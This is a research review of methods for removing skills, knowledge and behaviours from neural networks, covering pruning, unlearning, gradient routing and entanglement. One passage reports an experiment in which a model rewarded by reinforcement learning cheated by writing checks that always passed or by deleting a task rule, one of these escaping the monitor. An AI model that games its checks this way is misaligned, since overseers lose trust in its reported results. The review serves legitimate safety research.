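Damaging a network can take far fewer neurons if they are chosen deliberately. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), switching off three selected neurons in Qwen2.5 models raised perplexity from single digits to tens of thousands. The same three neurons were critical in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Learning a very wide range of tasks evidently did not protect these models from this kind of damage. But switching off these neurons ruins the model's language ability in general, so the result is weak evidence of how easily someone could remove one behaviour and keep the rest.

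## Can one skill be cut out of a network trained on many?

Switching off three well-chosen neurons can wreck a language model, but removing one skill without damaging the others is harder. Ordinary training does nothing to keep skills in separate parts of a network, and how much they overlap can vary between training runs.

### Parity tasks that build on one another

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied the problem with an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. Each input consists of control bits followed by task bits. Each control bit stands for one skill, which has its own fixed set of task bits. When one control bit is on, the network has to give the parity of that skill's task bits, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. When several control bits are on, it has to give the parity of all those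 skills' task bits together.

Suppose there are three skills, each with three task bits, and the task bits are 101 110 100.

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of 1s | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 101 110 100 | 5 | 1 |

The last answer is also the parity of the three answers above it (0, 0 and 1). A network that has learned the simple skills can therefore combine them, which is much easier than finding the parity of nine bits from scratch.

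This shortcut made a large difference in a harder version of the task, with four skills of four bits each. Of 40 networks with two hidden layers trained on both the simple skills and the combined one, 27 learned the combined skill within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 trained only on the combined skill did. For some narrow skills, the practical approach may therefore be to train a network broadly and then remove what isn't needed. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that developers can train good specialised systems directly in many real domains.

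### Pruning for one skill and testing for another

For the pruning experiment, they trained networks on six simple skills, numbered 0 to 5, and two combined ones. Skill 012 combined the first three and skill 345 combined the last three. To keep skill 012 and remove everything else, they

1. switched off each hidden neuron in turn and measured how much the average loss on skill 012 changed, in either direction;
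2. deleted neurons one after another, starting with those that had made the least difference;
3. trained the pruned network for another 1,000 steps to see how much of a combined skill came back.

The last stage tests whether a skill is dormant. Its 1,000 training steps used only examples of a combined skill, so they were too few to learn it from scratch. If the skill returned, pruning must have left part of its mechanism in place.

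Accuracy on skill 012 fell quickly as Michaud and colleagues pruned neurons, but the extra training restored it even after fairly heavy pruning. The training also often restored some of skill 345, the unwanted skill, which pruning had suppressed but not fully removed. This happened even when they had pruned as heavily as they could without permanently losing skill 012.

How entangled the two skills were depended strongly on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. In some networks, the skills were separate enough that pruning for one permanently removed the other, but in others trained on the same tasks they were not. A successful cut in one network is therefore weak evidence that the same cut will work in another, even if both perform equally well.

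The ranking tests neurons one at a time, so if two neurons can compensate for each other's removal, pruning may also delete both. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning strategy is simple and that a better one might separate the skills more successfully.

### Encouraging the network to use fewer neurons

They had more success when they trained the network further before pruning it. This training used only examples of skill 012 and added a penalty called the group lasso:

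L(total) = L(skill 012) + λ × Σ √(sum of the neuron's squared weights), summed over all neurons.

The penalty encourages concentrating a skill in few neurons. Two neurons whose weight vectors each have length 1 add 2 units to the penalty, while one neuron with the same total of squared weights has length √2 and adds about 1.41. The ℓ1 penalty that restored localisation under AdamW works similarly, but acts on single parameters instead of whole neurons.

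After 10,000 steps with λ = 0.001, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without harming skill 012, but they could no longer recover skill 345 at any level of pruning.

The penalty may help partly because the control bits for skills 3, 4 and 5 are always 0 in examples of skill 012. The weights on those inputs therefore have a gradient of zero, and only the penalty shrinks them. But catastrophic forgetting may also explain some of the loss, since the 10,000 steps included no examples of skill 345.

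### Python in a language model

Michaud and colleagues next pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to keep its ability to predict Python code. Testing every neuron separately would have taken too long, so they estimated each neuron's importance from gradients:

estimated importance = |Σ θ · ∂L/∂θ|, summed over the neuron's weights.

This is a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would change if all those weights were set to zero. It correlated only moderately with the effects of real ablations.

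The loss on Python documents rose quickly even under light pruning. Training with the group lasso before pruning slowed this rise but slightly reduced the model's performance. However, pruning without the group lasso and then retraining briefly on Python recovered the lost performance and seemed more efficient overall.

After moderate retraining, the model performed about as well with random parts deleted as with the parts of lowest estimated importance deleted. If the model had contained a distinct set of Python neurons, deleting parts according to a good importance ranking should have spared them and worked better than random deletion. This suggests that the model's Python ability is spread widely through it.

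This is weaker evidence than the parity experiment, because a language model can learn a good deal of Python from the retraining documents, which may have hidden an initial advantage for the ranking. Michaud and colleagues also measured performance only on Python, so they could not tell whether the pruned models had lost other skills.

### Facts that share a passage

The wording of the training text can also affect how selectively a model forgets. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned three language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on 862 facts about 100 invented people. Some copies of the models learned each fact from a separate sentence, while others learned from short biographies that each combined all the facts about one person. Wu and colleagues then tried to make the models forget 100 facts spread across these people.

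They used two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training rule and moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the text to be forgotten. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits that text, and then subtracts the resulting change from the original:

θ(new) = θ − α × (θ(overfitted) − θ).

More steps of gradient ascent, or a larger α, make the model forget more but usually also do more damage to what it should keep. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the trade-off at many strengths and summarised it as a single score. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost the facts to be kept as fast as the facts to be forgotten, and a score of 1 would mean that it lost only the facts to be forgotten.

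The table shows averages over the three models, both methods and two versions of the unlearning text. Both versions used newly written descriptions of individual facts.

| How the model learned the facts | What it had to forget | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 100 scattered facts | 0.63 |
| Three differently worded sentences per fact | 100 scattered facts | 0.64 |
| Biographies | 100 scattered facts | 0.50 |
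| Biographies | All 102 facts about 12 people | 0.55 |
| Biographies made of separate sentences, one per fact | 100 scattered facts | 0.61 |

On average, the models that learned from ordinary biographies could not forget selectively at all. They knew the facts about as well as the models that had seen one sentence per fact, so weaker learning does not explain the failure. The unlearning text does not explain it either, because it did not mention the facts to be kept. Putting each fact in a separate sentence within the biography removed most of the problem, so sharing a passage seems to matter less than sharing a sentence.

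Models also forgot more successfully when they had to forget every fact about a person rather than scattered facts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the facts to be forgotten matching the passages the model had learned from. Another possible reason is that the model didn't have to retain any other facts about the same person. Wu and colleagues did not examine the models' circuits, so it is unclear whether facts from the same sentence share parameters or whether recalling one helps the model recall another.

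One recommendation is to rewrite sensitive passages before training so that facts someone may later want removed are distinct from the rest. Developers would have to guess which facts those will be.

### Neurons that multiply

The type of neuron may matter as well. A standard ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. A bilinear neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

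ReLU neuron: max(0, w·x)
bilinear neuron: (w·x) × (v·x).

In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of network on two overlapping tasks. The input had three blocks of numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The first task was to multiply numbers from x₁ and x₂ and add up the products with fixed weights, and the second was to do the same with x₂ and x₃. The network had to output the sum of both results. The researchers then tried to remove the first task and keep the second.

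Most neurons in the ReLU network responded to all three blocks. In the bilinear network, every active neuron served only one of the tasks, and many neurons did nothing. When Nema and colleagues deleted the neurons that contributed most to the first task, the bilinear network lost nearly all of its performance on that task but kept over 90% of its performance on the second. In the ReLU network, performance on the two tasks declined together.

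Unlearning by further training gave similar results. When both networks trained only on the second task, the bilinear one lost the first task within 500 steps, while the ReLU one kept it longer. In another test, training rewarded errors on the first task and accuracy on the second. The bilinear network again lost more of the first task for a given amount of damage to the second, although its performance declined as the tasks became more complex.

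Bilinear neurons can separate tasks, but they may not always do so. If each block holds one number, the network has to compute x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. One neuron with w = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0) can compute x₁x₂ and a second can compute x₂x₃, so deleting the first leaves the second task intact. But the sum also equals (x₁ + x₃)x₂, so a single neuron with w = (1, 0, 1) and v = (0, 1, 0) can perform both tasks, and deleting it removes both. With larger blocks, each task can use a different direction in x₂, which prevents this merger. The paper's mathematical argument likewise applies to tasks whose components lie at right angles, and it assumes idealised training.

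Nema and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a clear algebraic structure. Llama-3.2-1B already has gated layers, which also multiply two signals together, yet pruning did not find a separate set of Python neurons in it. Multiplication alone is evidently not enough to make a language model's skills separable by this kind of pruning.

### Behaviours linked by documents

Two behaviours can become linked even if a model has never been trained to perform either. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) study cases where fine-tuning a model on one behaviour also brings out another. To create these links, they generated 1,000 documents for each of three invented characters, describing two behaviours as belonging together. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. They mixed the documents with an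 equal amount of ordinary web text and trained all the parameters of two language models on the mixture.

This training alone produced almost no sign of either behaviour. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of them, such as the rubber-duck explanations. The other behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions, depending on the character and model. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents. When the fine-tuning instead showed similar behaviours that the documents had not described, such as explaining science like a classroom teacher, the other behaviour appeared at most 10% of the time.

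The links did not always work in both directions. Fine-tuning one model to discourage friendships did not make it talk like a rubber duck, although the reverse effect was strong for the other two characters. Links could also form chains. When one set of documents paired behaviour A with B and another paired B with C, fine-tuning on A brought out C in 64% to 100% of answers.

Overlapping directions do not fully explain these links. Hahm and colleagues found a direction for each behaviour, removed the part of the first that lay along the second, and added the result to the model's activations. The second behaviour still appeared in 60% to 80% of answers at the most effective of the many settings tried. Each setting was tested with only ten answers, but the results suggest that two behaviours can depend on each other even when their measured directions are at right angles.

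Despite the link, unlearning could suppress one behaviour and spare the other. After training one of the models on the documents, Hahm and colleagues unlearned the second behaviour with a method called negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO makes unwanted answers less likely, but pushes less hard as their probability falls. If an answer had probability p₀ at the start and now has probability p, the strength of the push relative to gradient ascent is

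2 / (1 + (p₀/p)^β).

The strength of NPO's updates starts at 1. The experiments use a β of 0.1, so the strength falls to about 0.01 once each token of a 25-token answer has become 7.4 times less likely. This makes NPO less likely than gradient ascent to keep changing the model after it has forgotten the answer.

When they then fine-tuned the model on the first behaviour, it appeared in 98% to 100% of answers and the second in none, for all three characters. Without unlearning, the second had appeared in 49% to 93% of answers. A developer can therefore sometimes remove one of two linked behaviours and keep the other.

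However, Hahm and colleagues unlearned the second behaviour before it had appeared, so their experiment prevented a behaviour from emerging rather than removing an active one. The unlearning data also contained the same kinds of questions as the test. They do not report whether prompts or further training could bring the behaviour back, or how much unlearning affected the model's general abilities. They point out that developers would have to know about the link in advance.

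### Does finding a behaviour help to remove it?

NPO suppressed these behaviours without first locating them in the network. Many other methods first find the parameters that seem responsible and then change only those, in the hope of limiting damage to other behaviours. Researchers disagree about whether this first step helps.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which started much of the dispute, points out that a successful edit at one location does not show that edits work better where the evidence of localisation is stronger. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran controlled experiments on unlearning and also rejected the assumption that parameter location is in itself a guide to effective removal. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, summarise the two papers as showing that success does not depend causally on changing the parameters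 that localisation methods select.

Breaking any one step of a behaviour can stop it, and training can suppress an answer near the output while leaving every earlier step intact. A developer may therefore be able to make an answer disappear by changing the network in any of many places, including some that have little to do with storing the answer.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the kind of localisation matters. Their test cases include facts about which sport an athlete plays. In their account, MLP layers first look up the sport and add it to the residual stream, and other components later extract it to form an answer. Common methods, such as causal tracing, identify components with a strong effect on the output. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the layers that perform the lookup, partly by training simple classifiers to predict the sport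 from activations at different layers.

They edit the lookup stage because the knowledge might otherwise return. An edit that disables only the extraction stage leaves the sport in the residual stream, where someone may find another way to extract it, whereas stopping the lookup leaves nothing to extract. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, provide some support for this concern. They identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods hardly changed them. Ablating the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made models less vulnerable to prompts designed to recover it. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) also report strong results from combining a better localisation method with existing unlearning algorithms.

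These findings conflict less if they concern different questions. Editing the wrong place may be enough to stop a network from giving an answer, but the answer may be less likely to return if the edit is made where the knowledge is stored. This is difficult to test in an ordinary network because nobody knows for certain where the knowledge is, and comparing localisation methods shows only whether they agree.

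LACUNA avoids this problem by choosing where information will be stored before training. Boglioni and colleagues taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a different, randomly chosen 5% of the weights available for the experiment. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. The details of three groups were to be forgotten, and those of the other three kept.

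They then measured how well each unlearning method's changes matched the weights that stored the information to forget. The localisation score is the probability that a random weight that stored this information shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight that didn't. A perfect method would score 1, and indiscriminate changes would score 0.5.

SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does not try to locate the information first, scored highest among existing methods for email addresses in the smaller model, but reached only 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose a location before editing, scored no better and removed less of the information. Despite its low score, SimNPO removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well as a method that was given the correct location. This supports the sceptics, since a method can remove an answer while changing weights almost indiscriminately.

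OracleGrad, the method that was given the location, used a simple objective that raised the loss on the details to forget and lowered it on those to keep. It scored 0.915, retained the most of the information meant to be kept and caused less general damage than SimNPO. Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten addresses would return. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised, then asked it 200 times for the address of each of 100 forgotten people. OracleGrad leaked the fewest addresses, SimNPO somewhat more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex a large share.

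This is good evidence that editing the right weights can make removal last longer, but SimNPO resisted the same attack as well as OracleGrad did for numerical details. The two methods also used different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference between them. Comparing OracleGrad with a version that applies the same objective to all the weights would better isolate the effect of location.

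The experiments may also make selective forgetting look easier than it usually is. In preliminary tests, some methods did badly when the information to forget and the information to keep were of the same type. Boglioni and colleagues therefore always paired different types, such as forgetting email addresses and keeping birth cities. A real request, however, might be to forget one person's address and keep everyone else's.

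Existing methods do not find the right weights accurately enough to achieve the benefit that OracleGrad shows is possible. That benefit may also be smaller in ordinary networks, because LACUNA forced the information for each group into separate weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that networks may not normally store knowledge so locally. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to chosen parameters from the start.

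## Can training keep a behaviour apart so that it can be removed cleanly?

If developers decided in advance which parameters a behaviour could use, they would not have to search for it later. The curricula of Bruijns and colleagues gave two tasks partly separate routes, but did not let developers choose where those routes would be. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets developers choose which parameters selected training examples can change, and then delete those parameters after training.

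### Blocking the gradient

Gradient routing does not change the forward run, which produces the network's answer. It blocks or weakens parts of the backward run, which calculates the gradients. For an activation a and a mask m, the code replaces a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the network's answer does not change. If m is 1, learning proceeds as usual, and if m is 0, no gradient passes back through that activation. The mask can differ for each example or even each word.

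In a first demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the rest, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A second network, given only the last 16 numbers, learned to redraw 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Training on only one group of digits would not have achieved this, because a network trained that way can usually compress the other group fairly well too.

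To remove knowledge from language models, they

1. added new neurons to some of the layers;
2. trained the model from scratch, and on selected words in the unwanted text reduced or even reversed learning in the original parts of those layers, while the new neurons learned normally;
3. deleted the new neurons and trained briefly on the text to be kept, to repair the damage.

The test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about 20% of the total.

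### Absorption

A developer who could label every unwanted example would have a simpler option, data filtering, which leaves those examples out of training. But labels are rarely complete. When Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 of them. They attribute this to absorption, the tendency of unlabelled examples to settle in the same place as labelled examples of the same kind. In their account,

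1. labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region;
2. those features also help with similar unlabelled examples, which reduces the error on them;
3. a smaller error produces a smaller gradient, so the rest of the network learns less from the unlabelled examples.

A small calculation shows how this can work. Suppose a network's output on unwanted examples is f + s, where f comes from removable parameters and s from the rest, and the correct output is 1. Both start at zero. A labelled example changes only f, while an unlabelled one changes f and s equally, in proportion to the remaining error. If a fraction q of the examples have labels, s grows (1 − q) times as fast as f. Learning stops when they add up to 1, which gives

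s = (1 − q) / (2 − q).

When half the examples are labelled, s ends at 1/3, so deleting f removes two thirds of the behaviour. When 90% are labelled, s ends at 0.09. If the labelled examples were filtered out instead, the unlabelled ones would eventually drive s to 1 in both cases.

This happens only if the removable parameters are active on unlabelled examples. If they were switched off, f could not reduce the error, and s would again reach 1. Cloud and colleagues saw something similar with DEMix, an older method that gives each kind of text its own module and runs only one module at a time. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forest module improved the model's predictions on forest stories, because the other module had learned from far more text.

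Absorption can also extend beyond the labelled words. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed gradients for the single word "California" to one number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, and increasing it made the model write about California.

In their largest test, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 rise on texts about hazardous biology. After brief repair on general text and retraining on two biology examples, the biology loss was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. The deletion had a lasting selective effect, but it was much smaller than the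 initial rise in loss.

Gradient routing also lost its advantage in the forest experiment when every story had a label, and filtering resisted retraining best. After Cloud and colleagues corrected for general damage, gradient routing resisted retraining about as well as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text.

### Selective Gradient Masking

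*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then sets to zero those of the parameters that should not change. Blocking the gradient at an activation, by contrast, also changes the gradients of everything before it, which disrupts training, and fails to protect the weights that carry a neuron's output onwards.

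In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training followed three rules:

| Text | Forward run | Backward run | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | Normal | Gradients of general parameters set to zero | Reserved only |
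| A random 10% of other articles | Reserved parameters set to zero | Normal | General only |
| The other 90% | Normal | Normal | All |

The backward rule stops data labelled as biology from changing the general parameters. The forward rule trains the general parameters to work alone, so that other abilities do not come to depend on the reserved ones. At the end of training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero.

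They compared the result with two kinds of filtering. A weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a high figure means poor performance.

| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
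| Related subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The figures for general subjects are negative under filtering because filtering freed computation for training on more general text. SGTM has a penalty on general subjects, reported as 5% in one part of the paper and 6% in another. It removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the related subjects. Compared with the weak filter, it removed only a little more biology and lost far more of the related subjects. The better method therefore depends on how much harm the last traces of biology could do. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM gives the better trade-off because it removed more biology at any given level of performance on other text.

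Much of the penalty on biology was present before the reserved parameters were deleted. It was already 85%, so the model had never learned the subject well. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and fewer masked gradients, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. That version is closer to teaching a model something and then removing it, but the removal is less complete.

### Relearning and leakage

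Shilov and colleagues tested whether the removed biology knowledge would return by training each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. The RMU model needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models 350 each. SGTM might have been slow only because its general performance was worse, so they repeated the test with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss as SGTM. In that test, SGTM took about as long as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so part of the removal was probably superficial, but most of it lasted about as well as if the model had never been trained on the biology articles.

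A second experiment measured how much information from unlabelled text leaks into the parameters that remain. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage under filtering is 100% by definition. Under SGTM, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all are tiny by current standards.

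Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. With all masks switched off, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved parameters than in the general ones, relative to the size of the parameters, and English text did the opposite, as expected if absorption was occurring. But the general parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

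### Larger models and unwanted behaviours

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds removable modules to each MLP layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch any combination of subjects on or off after a single training run, whereas data filtering needs a new run for each combination.

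When all the text had labels, GRAM closely matched filtering at almost every size. So did a simpler method, which trains a base model without the four subjects and then adds a LoRA adapter for each. Separating the subjects during pretraining therefore had no clear advantage for removal when labels were complete. GRAM removed more than the other two methods when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the text. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a lower score on the removed subjects means better removal. GRAM scored 0.60 on those subjects, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. Even 0.60 is far from zero, partly because general knowledge of language helps to predict any text.

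Roland and colleagues attribute this advantage to absorption but have not tested this directly. They warn that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially. The AI company Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

These experiments removed knowledge, but in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a behaviour called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They froze a pretrained model and added two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to remove. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flagged answers that seemed to cheat. Training on flagged answers changed only the removable neurons, while training on all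 other answers changed both sets. The model also trained on a separate task with the removable neurons switched off.

In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and return both its solution and the code to check it. It could cheat by writing a check that always passed or by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once. The monitor could detect the first cheat but not the second.

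Penalising the answers that the monitor flagged stopped the first kind of cheating, but the model then deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, the complete model used the first kind in up to 38% of answers. Deleting the removable neurons cut all cheating to nearly zero, and the share of problems the model solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. When Ward and colleagues let every answer change both sets of neurons and then deleted one set, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

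The behaviour was removed cleanly, but this is not evidence of absorption, because there were few undetected examples to absorb. The model was already earning rewards from the first kind of cheating, so it had little to gain from the second and hardly ever tried it.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using a fixed set of examples. Ward and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on recorded attempts at coding tasks, half of which involved cheating, and labelled only 20% of the cheating attempts. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model whose training data contained no cheating. Without such a prompt, most methods led to cheating on less than about 5% of tasks, and gradient routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

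Ward and colleagues distinguish two effects that could explain the result. The removable neurons might reduce the error on unlabelled examples, as in the calculation above, or they might receive a larger share of each update. Ward and colleagues consider the evidence they have for both effects limited. In exploratory tests on small models, they did not find the strong separation in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues reported. Several studies have found that gradient routing handles missing labels better than filtering does, but the reason is less certain.

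In some of Ward and colleagues' experiments, the method failed because the complete model learned only to cheat and stopped producing honest answers for the other neurons to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the removable neurons and be lost when those neurons are removed.

### A controlled test of entanglement

Deleting reserved parameters works because the developer knows where they are. In the experiment introduced earlier, Wybitul and colleagues tested whether separation also helps unlearning methods that work without this information. They used SGTM only to produce models with different degrees of entanglement and never deleted the reserved parameters.

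Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with the same design and Wikipedia text as Shilov and colleagues' main experiment. The models used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps, and ordinary training before that. Wybitul and colleagues did not scatter the SGTM steps throughout training because they expected that absorption would then produce strong separation even with few such steps.

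They then checked that the models differed as intended. For each of 1,024 test examples, they averaged the final-layer activations, then compared these averages across subjects using three statistical measures. By all three measures, biology moved further from other text as masking increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. The models are therefore closer to two groups than to an evenly spaced series. As a control, they compared general and related subjects, which SGTM had treated alike. These also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as far. One likely reason is that articles on subjects such as medicine contain unlabelled biology. The measures describe only the final activations, so they do not show directly how many parameters or components the subjects share.

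Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), lowers the loss on text to be kept and raises it on biology:

L = loss(kept text) − λ × weighted loss(biology).

The method weights each word or word fragment by p^0.1, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct one. The weight is 0.99 when p is 0.9 and 0.50 when p is 0.001, so the method pushes hardest against the correct words and fragments to which the model already gives a high probability.

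Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the text to be kept while moving the parameters θ away from their original values θ₀:

L = loss(kept text) − λ × √(average of (θ − θ₀)²).

No biology text appears in this formula. The model forgets biology because the parameters move and nothing in the training protects it.

At the seventh of the model's 16 layers, RMU pushes the activations for biology text towards random directions and holds those for the kept text close to their original values. It changes only the MLP weights of that layer and the two before it.

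Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings for each method, with five repetitions per setting. They stopped a run if its biology loss rose clearly above that of a model trained without biology articles, since any further rise would reflect general damage. They then compared the models at the point where biology loss had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The table shows how much more the most entangled model lost than the most separated ones, which had masking in at least 60% of steps.

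| Method | Extra loss on kept text | Extra loss on related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges | Same order of models, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

The related subjects are a harder test because they are close to biology and the unlearning methods never trained on them. The WGA results are the most convincing because the two groups of models differed clearly on both kinds of text. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well on kept text as the most separated models, which does not fit the trend.

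In some comparisons, the removal method mattered more than entanglement. Losses on kept text were about a hundred times smaller under RMU than under WDR, so the fourfold difference under RMU separates very small losses. But RMU was also the method whose removal was quickly undone by further training in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. Wybitul and colleagues measured only collateral damage and did not test whether the removed biology knowledge would return.

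### What the test rules out

Earlier studies of entanglement kept the model fixed and changed the data or the unlearning method. For example, *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) removed the class "aquarium fish" from an image classifier and found that several existing methods most harmed the classification of other kinds of fish. This is consistent with entanglement, but the other fish may also be harder to classify for different reasons. The paper reports that its own method removed the class completely and kept accuracy high on the rest, so some of the damage may come from the existing methods and not the model.

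Wybitul and colleagues kept the text to be forgotten and the forgetting methods the same for every model, so neither can explain the differences between the models. This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage.

Wybitul and colleagues' results do not settle whether entanglement is responsible, because SGTM's masking may change other things too. SGTM concentrates biology in a small group of parameters, so localisation may also change. It trains the rest of the network to work without that group, which could make other abilities less sensitive to changes there. The model may also learn less biology in the first place, as the 85% penalty in Shilov and colleagues' experiment suggests. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's change from its own starting point, but an increase of 0.4 may not mean the same thing for a model that knew biology well as for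 one that barely knew it.

They also trained only one model at each level of masking, so the repetitions show how much results vary between unlearning runs but not between training runs. In Michaud and colleagues' parity networks, entanglement varied widely between training runs on the same tasks, and similar variation might explain the odd result for 20% masking. Training several models at each level would test this. A useful control would be to apply the same masks to a random 3.7% of articles instead of biology. If those models also lost less when they unlearned biology, the benefit would come from some other effect of masking, not from separating the subjects.

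## Are behaviours kept apart from the rest of a network fragile?

If entanglement makes a behaviour costly to remove, a behaviour that shares nothing with other tasks should be cheap to remove. A stronger claim is that such a behaviour is fragile. The argument for it divides a network's parameters into two groups: P, which affects the network's answers only on the behaviour's own data, and Q, which contains all the rest. It then has four steps:

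1. The loss on every other task depends only on Q, so L(other; P, Q) = L(other; Q).
2. Setting P to zero therefore removes the behaviour without harming any other task.
3. The derivative ∂L(other)/∂P is also zero, so training on other tasks will not repair P if something damages it.
4. The behaviour is therefore cheap to remove, and no other task's training maintains it.

No single publication seems to state the whole argument. This version combines claims from research on watermarks, backdoors and fine-tuning. Removal experiments can test steps 1 and 2, but step 3 concerns further training and needs separate evidence.

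Step 1 is a strong condition, and a gradient of zero does not establish it. Suppose another task's loss is (p² − 1)² and training has set the parameter p to 1. The loss and its derivative are both zero there, but setting p to 0 raises the loss to 1. A well-trained network has small gradients for almost all its parameters, so researchers have to ablate parameters to find out whether other tasks use them.

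If step 1 holds, it guarantees only that a successful cut won't harm the network's other behaviours. Researchers may still be unable to find P, and cutting only part of it may not stop the behaviour.

### Tying a watermark to the main task

Of published work, *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to arguing that behaviours kept apart from the rest of a network are easy to remove. A watermark helps a developer prove that someone has copied a model. The developer trains the model to give unexpected answers to a set of secret inputs, and another model that gives the same answers is probably a copy.

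Developers can add a watermark with little loss of accuracy because large networks have spare capacity. Jia and colleagues argue that this spare capacity also makes watermarks easy to remove, because the network roughly splits its parameters into one set for the main task and another for the watermark. In a small network with 32 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits, watermarked images activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones.

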